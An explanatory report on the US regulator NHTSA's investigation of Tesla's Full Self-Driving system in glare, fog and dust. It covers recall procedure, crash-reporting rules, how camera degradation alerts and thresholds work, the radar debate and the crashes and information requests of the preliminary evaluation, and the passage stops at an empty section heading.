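# NHTSA's investigation of Tesla Full Self-Driving in poor visibility: from preliminary evaluation to possible recall

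## NHTSA, recalls and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that Tesla sells for its cars. It steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. The agency is concerned that FSD fails to detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough, or detects it too late to give the driver a useful warning. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a second, deeper stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The case could lead to a recall or close without one.

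### Regulation after the sale

Manufacturers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes. They can then sell the vehicles without prior government approval, which the European Union requires. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and began running a small number commercially in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened a query that same day into the data behind the certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

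The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. None specifies how well a driver assistance system must perform in fog or low sun, so FSD cannot fail a federal test on that point. NHTSA can instead investigate defects in vehicles already on the road. This power extends to software. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) treats driver assistance systems as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Safety Act, the main federal law on vehicle safety.

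Under that Act, a safety defect is one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when an accident happens. The defect can be in how the vehicle performs or in how the manufacturer built it, and a car that meets every standard can still have one. "Unreasonable" is hard to define because every car carries some risk, so courts have developed tests for deciding which risks are unreasonable.

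When vehicles have a safety defect or violate a federal standard, the manufacturer must carry out a recall, which means notifying NHTSA and the vehicles' owners and fixing the problem free of charge. Some defects can be fixed entirely by an over-the-air update, which is software the manufacturer sends to the car wirelessly, without a workshop visit. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect itself must report it and carry out the recall even if there has been no investigation.

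### The route from a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) runs the investigations. Its staff start by screening owner complaints, news stories, crash reports, and the early warning data that manufacturers must file on deaths, injuries and claims. Most of what ODI screens never becomes a formal case. Anyone can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026, for example, a petitioner sent ODI three links to video footage and alleged that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

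When the reports point to a possible defect, ODI opens a preliminary evaluation. It looks for similar crashes and usually sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter with numbered questions and demands for documents. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a late or incomplete answer can cost the manufacturer up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the end of this stage, ODI either closes the case or upgrades it.

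The upgrade leads to an engineering analysis, in which ODI examines the design, the test data and the manufacturer's records more closely and may run its own tests. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last investigative step. The Associated Press, in a March 2026 story carried by Newsday, called it "a more serious level of scrutiny". An upgrade means that ODI saw enough in the preliminary evaluation to keep investigating, not that it has found a defect.

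The case then ends in a recall or is closed without one. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one, and they can do so at any stage, including during the preliminary evaluation. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

After a recall, ODI can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. It did this in 2024 with Tesla's recall of Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system. ODI sent Tesla questions on 7 May 2024, and an NHTSA memo shows it granting more time for some of the attachments in late August.

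### FSD, Autopilot and Level 2

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the engineering analysis, describes FSD as a system that relies exclusively on cameras and software. The software uses the camera images to locate the road, other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals, and projects a path forward. Given a destination, FSD can follow a route through a city, handling turns, traffic lights and lane changes. Tesla first sold it to the public as FSD Beta and later renamed it FSD (Supervised). The investigation covers both.

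Autopilot does less than FSD. It mainly combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla designed it mainly for highways, and it doesn't take the car through a city. The two products share much of their history, and news stories often treat them as one, but ODI has investigated them separately. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to report the miles driven with FSD and with Autopilot as different driving modes.

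In regulatory terms, though, both are Level 2 systems. The levels come from SAE, the engineering society whose scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). NHTSA uses these definitions:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with steering or with speed, but not both at once | Drives, fully engaged |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed together in some circumstances | Drives, fully engaged |
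| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within set limits | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
| 5 | Performs the whole task in all circumstances | Rides as a passenger |

Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who has to watch the road, which has little to do with how skilfully the car drives. A Level 2 system could go for hours without a mistake and remain Level 2, because the driver is supposed to monitor it the whole time and step in without being asked. Tesla accepts in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous".

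Tesla could argue that because the driver must watch the road at all times, a driver who hits something in fog has failed to do so, whatever the cameras saw. ODI doesn't treat the label as settling the matter. In the July letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. It also listed public statements by Tesla, including a post that called FSD "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car", and asked the company whether each one implies more capability than the system has. Drivers can supervise FSD only if they know when it has stopped working, so the case concerns warnings as much as vision.

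### The Standing General Order

Before 2021 NHTSA had no dependable way to learn about crashes involving driver assistance. Reports came in late and varied between manufacturers. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order (SGO), which requires named manufacturers and operators, including Tesla, to report certain crashes on public roads. Owners and dealers do not have to report them.

Under the version now in force, a manufacturer must report a crash if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it began and at least one of these things happened:

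- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another "vulnerable road user"

The report is due within five days of the manufacturer receiving notice of the crash. A news story or an unverified customer claim counts as notice. Reporting duties are wider for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above) and extend to some crashes with only property damage.

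This version is the third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, and it loosened the rules. Under the April 2023 version, companies had to report a crash within one day if it killed someone, put someone in hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and send an update on the tenth day. Reports of crashes that led only to a tow-away or an air bag deployment were due in five days. The amendment set a five-day deadline for all of these reports and dropped the tow-away criterion for Level 2 systems. It also ended monthly filings from companies with nothing to report, and most duplicate reports of the same crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* presents the changes as a way to keep the safety benefits with less burden.

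Without the dropped criterion, Tesla no longer has to report some FSD crashes. Suppose a Tesla using FSD runs into the back of another car in fog and has to be towed, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Tesla had to report such a crash in May 2025 but would not have to now. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, objected to such carve-outs in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, and complained that the amendment did little about companies that underreport. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends the narrower scope by arguing that "fender bender" reports rarely give investigators much to act on. That seems right for scraped bumpers but less convincing for cars that have to be towed. In the same notice, NHTSA turned down a request to exempt Level 2 systems entirely and said it plans a rule to make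 the order permanent.

In August 2025 NHTSA separately opened an audit query, a check on whether a company is meeting its legal duties, into delays in Tesla's crash reports. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. Companies may ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the name of the system version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Without the first and third, an outsider may not be able to tell FSD from Autopilot. Hill and Parkinson (2026) ran into this problem in November, and their headline, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, doesn't specify which system was on. The reports also don't give crash rates, because companies don't have to state how many vehicles they have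 on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A count of FSD crashes from this data therefore can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than anything else, and the 2025 change makes even comparisons with Tesla's own earlier record unreliable.

The order has been effective for finding individual crashes worth a closer look, and without it there might well have been no FSD visibility case. By March 2026 ODI had counted nine crashes in that case. NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists SGO report numbers for seven of them and attributes the other two to Tesla's own information. None came from an owner's complaint to ODI.

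### The FSD visibility case by date

ODI has other Tesla matters open, including one that is easy to confuse with the visibility case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) is part of a separate preliminary evaluation of whether FSD commits traffic violations, for instance by misreading signals or lane markings.

- 17 October 2024: ODI opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on the strength of four crashes reported under the SGO. It covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, up to model year 2024.
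- 18 March 2026: ODI closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002. The estimate rose to 3,203,754 vehicles, with the range now running to model year 2026. The figure counts vehicles equipped with FSD, and says nothing about how many of them have a fault.
- 2 July 2026: ODI sent Tesla an information request with 24 numbered items, due on 12 August.
- 6 August 2026: ODI gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) sets out. The eight include the requests for data on each crash and for a full list of changes to the software. This is the latest confirmed event in the case, and there was no public sign of a resulting recall by early December 2026.

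## How FSD is meant to notice that its cameras cannot see

FSD's degradation detection system is meant to detect failing cameras and warn the driver. Tesla has published little about how it works, so most of what outsiders know comes from NHTSA's questions to the company and from Tesla's manuals.

### From camera image to takeover

The agency's questions imply a chain of five steps:

1. The cameras record images of the road, which FSD also uses to steer and brake.
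2. Software estimates from those images how far the view has deteriorated.
3. The software compares its estimate with a threshold.
4. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the car issues an alert.
5. The driver takes over, or FSD carries on with poorer performance, or FSD disengages.

Tesla probably uses a classifier (a program that learns from example images how to sort new ones) for the second and third steps. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the size of the training data, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in it, and the confidence value that triggers each alert. Those requests would make little sense if Tesla used a simple rule, such as flagging any image that is too bright.

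Some alerts may never reach the driver. NHTSA asked Tesla to count separately the alerts that appear on the screen, those that also make a sound, and those that are "non-driver facing". It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to issue the first alert, and how much time passes between that alert and disengagement. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second, so a delay at any step leaves the driver less distance to brake.

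The investigation mostly excludes ordinary bad weather. NHTSA's first letter to Tesla in the case, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear on its own. Wipers can generally deal with rain and headlights with darkness, but neither does much about fog, airborne dust or a low sun.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model S manual, lists direct sun and fog among the things that "can significantly degrade performance". According to Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, the car displays a message if a camera is obstructed or blinded, and self-driving features may then be unavailable. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, FSD may instead keep working, but less well, when something blocks a camera. Drivers who read these pages learn that fog is a problem in general,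 but only the car can tell them when the fog ahead has become too thick for its cameras.

Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* reports that a Cybertruck owner's screen showed "Multiple cameras blocked or blinded" in a snowstorm, followed by advice to clean the cameras or wait. That advice is reasonable for someone driving by hand, but it wouldn't tell someone using FSD to take over. By contrast, an executive said on Tesla's April 2025 earnings call that if one of the computers in a customer's car fails, the screen shows "red hands" and a request for the driver to take over.

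### What glare, fog and dust do to an image

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides a vehicle camera into a lens, a body, a colour filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture. A low sun can degrade the picture at more than one of these points. Some of its light scatters inside the lens and causes lens flare, which appears as streaks or a pale haze. Each pixel on the sensor also has a limit to how much light it can register, above which it outputs its maximum value and detail in that part of the scene is lost. The camera can shorten its exposure to avoid this, but then a car in shadow beneath the sun may come out almost black.

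Flare can hide road users from software. *FlareX* (2025), which presents a dataset for removing flare from images, includes examples where an object detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind the flare but found them after it was removed. These are a few chosen pictures and don't give a failure rate. According to *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver assistance cameras, earlier research mostly measured flare's effect on image quality and rarely tested its effect on object detection.

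Fog reduces contrast before light reaches the camera. Droplets scatter light from a distant car out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so the car fades towards the grey of its surroundings. A standard approximation for the remaining contrast is C = C₀ × e^(−3d/V), where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance to the object, and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. When visibility is 100 metres, a car keeps about 22% of its contrast at 50 metres and about 4% at 104 metres. Software can increase faint contrast, but doing so also amplifies the noise in the image.

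Dust scatters light in a similar way and also absorbs some of it. It can be much patchier than fog. A truck on a dry shoulder can raise a cloud that nearly blocks the cameras' view within a second or two, which gives the detection system less time to respond.

A neural network still produces an output when it receives a bad image, and that output can include things that aren't there or miss things that are. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (Hamilton and Heckman, 2026) tested how well models described road scenes in fog and snow, using recordings kept out of the training data. The camera model had a hallucination rate above 90%, meaning that it mostly described things that weren't there. In the crashes in NHTSA's case, FSD made the opposite error and lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software that plans the car's path may be unable to distinguish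 an undetected car from an empty road, so FSD needs a separate check on whether the images are good enough to rely on.

Radar sends out its own radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and times the echoes, so sunlight has little effect on it. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Radar also measures closing speed directly, from the echo's shift in frequency.

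Radar has weaknesses too. It can't read traffic lights or painted lane markings, and echoes bouncing off barriers and road surfaces make it detect objects that aren't there. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists false, missing and unstable returns among radar's limits, and notes that rain and snow affect it somewhat. Older automotive radar also measures height poorly, if at all, so it can struggle to tell a stopped truck from an overhead sign.

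### The move to cameras alone

Teslas used to have a forward radar of this older kind as well as cameras. Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021) reported that the company announced in May 2021 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have one. Tesla called the new arrangement Tesla Vision. A month earlier its chief executive, Elon Musk, had described radar as one of the last "crutches" he wanted to remove. The Driven, an electric-car news site, quoted Tesla as saying its other models would keep radar until the company judged the time right.

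The first camera-only cars could do less than the ones they replaced. HotHardware's *Tesla Model 3, Model Y Ditch Radar To Adopt Camera-Based 'Tesla Vision'* reports that Tesla capped Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, at 75 mph and made the cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle in front. Tesla evidently wasn't yet confident that cameras could do everything the radar had done. Safety bodies were also wary. Krisher (2021), writing for the Associated Press, reported that NHTSA had removed check marks for four features, including automatic emergency braking, from its web pages for the two models. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its top rating. All three were reacting to the change of hardware, so their decisions aren't evidence of how well the cameras performed.

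Older cars went through the same transition. The investigation covers cars from model year 2016 onward, many of which were built with a radar that FSD no longer uses. Some unused parts remain in place, and Tesla's *2021+ Model X Service Manual* notes that the radar heater has had no function since the company introduced Tesla Vision.

NHTSA says that when Tesla began the transition in mid-2021, it developed the degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

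### Two versions and a new way of reading the cameras

In its July letter, NHTSA names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The first is presumably the original system or a descendant of it. The second is probably the update that Tesla started developing on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to the agency. NHTSA hasn't said so outright, but it did ask Tesla whether each crashed car had the Ranker installed. In machine learning a ranker puts items in order, so a guess from the name is that the newer version grades images from better to worse, whereas the older one sorted them into usable and unusable.

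In March 2026 ODI still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes under investigation.

Tesla has said much more in public about "direct photon counting", which is meant to improve what the cameras see. On the April 2025 earnings call, Colin Langan of the bank Wells Fargo asked how a camera-only car would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk answered that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that Tesla bypasses the image signal processor, which washes out the picture, and works from the sensor's own readings. He said the car can then drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog it sees slightly better than the average person. He gave no measurements. NHTSA summarised Tesla's public position as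 a claim that the technique "eliminates" the degradation from glare.

The name "photon count" is a little misleading, because an ordinary image sensor doesn't count individual photons. Its pixels build up electric charge in proportion to the light that hits them, and "photon count" seems to mean the raw sensor values. Using those values could well help, because a 12-bit sensor reading distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while a standard picture distinguishes only 256 per colour. Converting the reading to a picture can therefore merge faint differences that a neural network might have used to pick out a car against a bright sky.

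But raw readings can only recover what the sensor registered. If a pixel has hit its maximum, the raw value is just that maximum. Lens flare adds stray light before the sensor measures anything, and fog has already removed most of the contrast by then. So there is physical reason to expect an improvement in glare, probably a large one in some scenes, but not to think the problem has gone away. There is much less reason to expect a big gain in fog or dust.

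Tesla's public evidence is thin. *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (Tesla North, 2026) describes a pair of images that Musk posted in May 2026. One was washed out, and the other showed cars and lane markings clearly in the same light. The images show that the detail survived in that scene, but not how far away FSD can detect a stopped car in glare or how often it fails to.

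Tesla gave NHTSA a fuller account in a presentation on 22 July 2025, which included data captured in low visibility. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to withhold the marked material, arguing that competitors could exploit it. Tesla also claimed confidentiality for its entire answer to a follow-up email, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

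It is also unclear which cars have photon counting. In July 2026, NHTSA asked which hardware and FSD releases use it, and whether it works differently on different hardware. The age of the hardware may well matter. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that the computers and cameras in Hardware 3, which Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023, aren't good enough for driving without supervision. That is a harder task than supervised FSD, but the same cameras have to cope with glare.

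Photon counting could also give Tesla a reason to relax the warning threshold. If the cameras cope better with glare, the old threshold would produce unnecessary alerts. But if Tesla overestimated the improvement, relaxing the threshold would lead to more missed warnings. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds of either failsafe because of photon counting.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

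Any threshold produces two kinds of error, missed poor visibility and false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a car drives for 10,000 minutes and its cameras cannot see well enough in 50 of them. The table compares a sensitive threshold, which catches 90% of the bad minutes but raises an alarm in 2% of the good ones, with a strict threshold, which catches 70% and raises an alarm in 0.2%.

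| | View too poor (50 minutes) | View good enough (9,950 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True positives: 45 sensitive, 35 strict | False positives: 199 sensitive, 20 strict |
| **No alert** | False negatives: 5 sensitive, 15 strict | True negatives: 9,751 sensitive, 9,930 strict |

With the sensitive threshold, about four alerts in five are false, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time. Good visibility is so much more common than poor visibility that even a small error rate in good conditions produces more false alerts than real ones. The strict threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alerts but triples the number of missed warnings. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier. NHTSA therefore asked for all four counts as well as the threshold, for each version of the failsafe. It also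 asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it had observed.

A missed warning from Tesla's system can kill someone, but frequent false alarms are also dangerous. If most alerts are wrong, drivers learn to ignore all of them, including the correct ones.

In 2024, owners complained that FSD's "degraded" warning went off repeatedly in bad weather. On 26 October, nine days after ODI opened its investigation, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, promised a fix. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* describes the result. Instead of repeated alerts with sounds, the screen shows which camera is obstructed, a notice that features may be limited and a tip on clearing the view. Model 3 and Model Y drivers can swipe away the notice containing the tip.

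NHTSA's July letter describes a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This is very likely the same redesign. The agency asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of its effect on safety. The new notice gives more information and is probably an improvement for a dirty camera in steady rain, but it seems a poor fit for sudden glare or a dust cloud, when the driver has a few seconds and should be looking at the road. Tesla could have kept a loud alert for those cases and a quiet one for dirt, but whether it did isn't public.

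### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a Tesla using FSD approaches a stopped car at 65 mph (29 m/s) and FSD doesn't brake. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². The car travels about 44 metres during the reaction and another v²/2a = 29²/14 ≈ 60 metres under braking. The driver therefore needs the alert at least 104 metres before the stopped car, a distance the Tesla would cover in about 3.6 seconds at its original speed.

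With 1 second of warning, the car hits the obstacle at 65 mph before the driver has touched the brake. With 2.5 seconds, the driver brakes for the last 29 metres but still hits it at about 47 mph, with roughly half the original energy. Avoiding a moving obstacle takes less warning. If the car ahead is travelling at a steady 45 mph, about 2.1 seconds is enough.

Fog makes this harder because the obstacle may not be visible from 104 metres away. If a stopped car only emerges from the fog at 60 metres, an alert triggered by seeing it will come too late at 65 mph, however quickly the software works. The system has to respond to the fog itself, while the road ahead still looks empty. Alternatively, the Tesla could slow to about 45 mph, a speed from which it could stop within 60 metres with the same reaction time and braking.

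The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption, and research on takeovers suggests that many drivers need longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites, of 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, gives an average of 1.14 seconds. In the example above, the required warning would be about 4.8 seconds with the slower average and 3.2 with the faster one.

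A minority of drivers also take far longer than the rest, which an average doesn't show. Most of the studies in the review that recommended a fixed warning time chose one between 5 and 15 seconds. Longer warnings aren't always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

This research concerns Level 3 systems, whose drivers may be reading or watching a video when the takeover request comes. Someone supervising FSD should already be watching the road and ought to react faster. But a takeover procedure doesn't help if the alert never asks the driver to take over, and the driver may have relaxed after hours of uneventful driving. In the crashes ODI had reviewed by March 2026, the system gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. The agency didn't give the intervals in seconds, but they were probably shorter than 3.6 seconds.

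The same review has some bearing on the missing chime. In one of its experiments, drivers who were on the phone took an average of 2.56 seconds to take over after a visual alert alone and 2.11 seconds when the alert also had a sound. Sound saved drivers watching a video the same 0.45 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels 13 metres. Individual drivers varied by a second or more, so one experiment doesn't settle the matter, but one would expect sound to help because it reaches drivers who are looking away from the screen, as drivers supervising FSD should be.

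### The argument over radar

Tesla's basic case for cameras is that people drive with their eyes. On the April 2025 call, Musk compared the car's cameras and neural networks to human eyes and brains, and said they would have "the same strengths and weaknesses". He also argued that Tesla's system is cheaper, which allows it to go into millions of vehicles. He called the sensor suite used by Waymo, the robotaxi company, expensive, and estimated that a Tesla costs perhaps a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car.

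Musk's technical argument concerns conflicts between sensors. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose which to use. Relying on the radar means braking for overhead signs, but ignoring it in every conflict makes it pointless. In messages to Electrek, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. That was a defensible view of the older radar Tesla had been using. In the same exchange, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this and says such radar is now widespread.

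Matching human drivers isn't much of a safety case in poor visibility, because people also crash in fog and glare. People can at least lower a visor, move their heads and slow down when unsure, while a fixed camera depends on software for anything comparable. Some Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents aren't public.

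Engineers who favour radar argue mainly that radar and cameras fail at different times. Eight cameras give a car some protection against dirt on one lens, but fog affects all eight at once. Radar would also help the car judge its cameras. A camera-only system has to assess its images from the images themselves, but if radar detects a large object that the cameras have missed, the car has independent evidence that something is wrong. Possenti and colleagues describe a system that uses radar as a reference for diagnosing faults in cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

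Recent experiments mostly support adding radar. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (*Radar2Plan*, 2026) tested seven combinations of camera, lidar and "4D" radar, a newer kind that also measures height. They trained four types of driving planner on each combination and compared the planned paths with those the vehicles actually took over the next six seconds. Radar alone consistently beat cameras alone on both datasets, and adding radar to other sensors generally helped, especially in bad weather and poor light.

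However, their camera model used images of only 192 by 288 pixels, and the whole benchmark had about 27,000 samples, far less data than Tesla trains on. The planners also never controlled a vehicle, so the test couldn't show whether their mistakes would have led to crashes. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that systems with a single 4D radar still perform worse at recognising objects than those with cameras and lidar, because the radar's returns are sparse and its field of view is limited. Together, these findings make a good case for using radar to supplement cameras in fog, but a poor one for replacing cameras with it.

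A car with radar would still need a degradation detection system. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a car with both radar and cameras could keep driving smoothly after its cameras had stopped contributing. NHTSA's allegation doesn't depend on which sensors Tesla uses, and Tesla could in principle correct the alleged defect with cameras alone.

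## The preliminary evaluation, October 2024 to March 2026

ODI's preliminary evaluation, PE24031, lasted 17 months, during which its count of crashes rose from four to nine and it narrowed the problem it was investigating. When NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024, it described a failure of FSD's engineering controls to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could cover almost any mistake the car made in fog. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it alleged more specifically that the degradation detection system failed to recognise that the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately.

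### The four original crashes

The only fatal crash of the four happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. According to an Associated Press story carried by KQED, a collision between two vehicles had closed the left lane. Two people in a Toyota 4Runner pulled over and got out to help manage traffic. A red 2021 Tesla Model Y then struck the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

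Johna Story was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash linked to Tesla's driving automation. *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, reports that blinding sun glare had caused an earlier collision and that the Tesla was travelling at high speed with FSD engaged. Futurism describes footage of the Tesla driving into the sunset and veering left when a man waves at it.

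The earlier collision helps Tesla a little, because it suggests that someone driving by hand might have hit the 4Runner too. But a degradation detection system should recognise glare that bad. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on what FSD did.

NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November 2023, but the Arizona police put it just after 5 p.m. on 27 November. Arizona is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so that was just after midnight on the 28th in UTC. Tesla probably took the date from a vehicle log kept in UTC and didn't convert it.

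Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The rules then in force required a manufacturer to report a fatal crash within one day of receiving notice of it. The case documents don't give the date Tesla received notice, so the delay alone doesn't prove a breach.

Much less is public about the other three crashes. One involved a reported injury. NHTSA wrote that in all four, a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, but it didn't say which condition was present in each crash.

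ODI opened the case on the basis of four crashes. It covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles: the 2016–2024 Model S and Model X, the 2017–2024 Model 3, the 2020–2024 Model Y and the 2023–2024 Cybertruck. ODI wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it, and whether there had been other similar crashes. It also asked which software changes Tesla had made that might affect how FSD handled poor visibility, and how Tesla assessed their effect on safety.

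Michael Brooks, who runs the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, saw this as a departure from the Autopilot investigation. He told the Associated Press that NHTSA had previously put responsibility on the driver and was now looking at whether the system could detect hazards at all. That was a fair reading in October 2024. By March 2026 the allegation again depended partly on the driver, because it concerned warnings that a driver would have to act on. The same story reported Tesla's standing position that FSD can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times.

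### The letter of November 2024

On 5 November 2024 NHTSA sent Tesla an information request with seven items, due on 18 December. Tesla had to provide:

1. a list of every vehicle that had ever had FSD activated in the United States, with its hardware version
2. the miles those vehicles had driven each month since January 2016, in total and by driving mode
3. details of every crash in reduced visibility with FSD engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it began
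4. every test, study or investigation related to the alleged defect
5. every change to FSD related to it, including any planned for the next 120 days
6. every alert FSD could produce about poor visibility, including those the driver never sees
7. Tesla's own assessment of the alleged defect, its causes and the risk it posed

The third item was much broader than the SGO. NHTSA defined a crash as any impact that caused or allegedly caused damage, injury or death, and included cases where FSD had contributed to a collision between other road users. A collision in fog that only dented a bumper would count, even though the SGO might not have required Tesla to report it.

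For each crash, NHTSA asked how many visibility alerts the car had issued during the drive, how long before the crash the last one came, and the car's speed at impact. It also asked for video and data logs. Investigators could use these figures to work out whether the driver had a realistic chance of avoiding the crash. Tesla's answers aren't public.

For each software change, NHTSA asked Tesla for the reduction in crash rate it had expected and the reduction it had observed. Within three weeks of opening the case, NHTSA was also considering the possibility of a recall. It required Tesla to state whether it intended to file a safety recall for each change and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons.

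NHTSA also enclosed an email that Gregory Magno, then an ODI division chief, had sent to Tesla on 14 May 2024, before the investigation opened. A month before the email, Tesla had briefed ODI on its free trial of FSD and the change of name to FSD (Supervised). It had pointed to statements in the owner's manual, on the car's screen and in a YouTube video that the car was not autonomous and that drivers had to stay vigilant. Magno complained that Tesla's posts on X gave a different impression.

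Magno listed seven of these posts. In one, Tesla promoted the story of a man who had used FSD to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. In another, it shared a video of a driver whose hands were off the wheel, and wrote that FSD "can help reduce fatigue". Magno counted 50.3 million views for the second post and 212,500 for the cautionary YouTube video. He accepted that Tesla could communicate with the public as it saw fit, but asked it to make its messages consistent with its own instructions.

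NHTSA's reason for including the email in a case about fog and glare appears in the sixth item, where it asked how each alert manages the system's "conveyed confidence", meaning how capable the car appears to the driver. Someone who has seen FSD presented as a chauffeur will probably wait longer before stepping in, and so needs a clearer and earlier warning. NHTSA also wrote that drivers in the four crashes may not have known that they had to decide whether conditions were suitable for FSD. Tesla could reply that it explains this in its manuals, which do list fog and direct sun as limitations.

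### Tesla's answers and the follow-up in 2025

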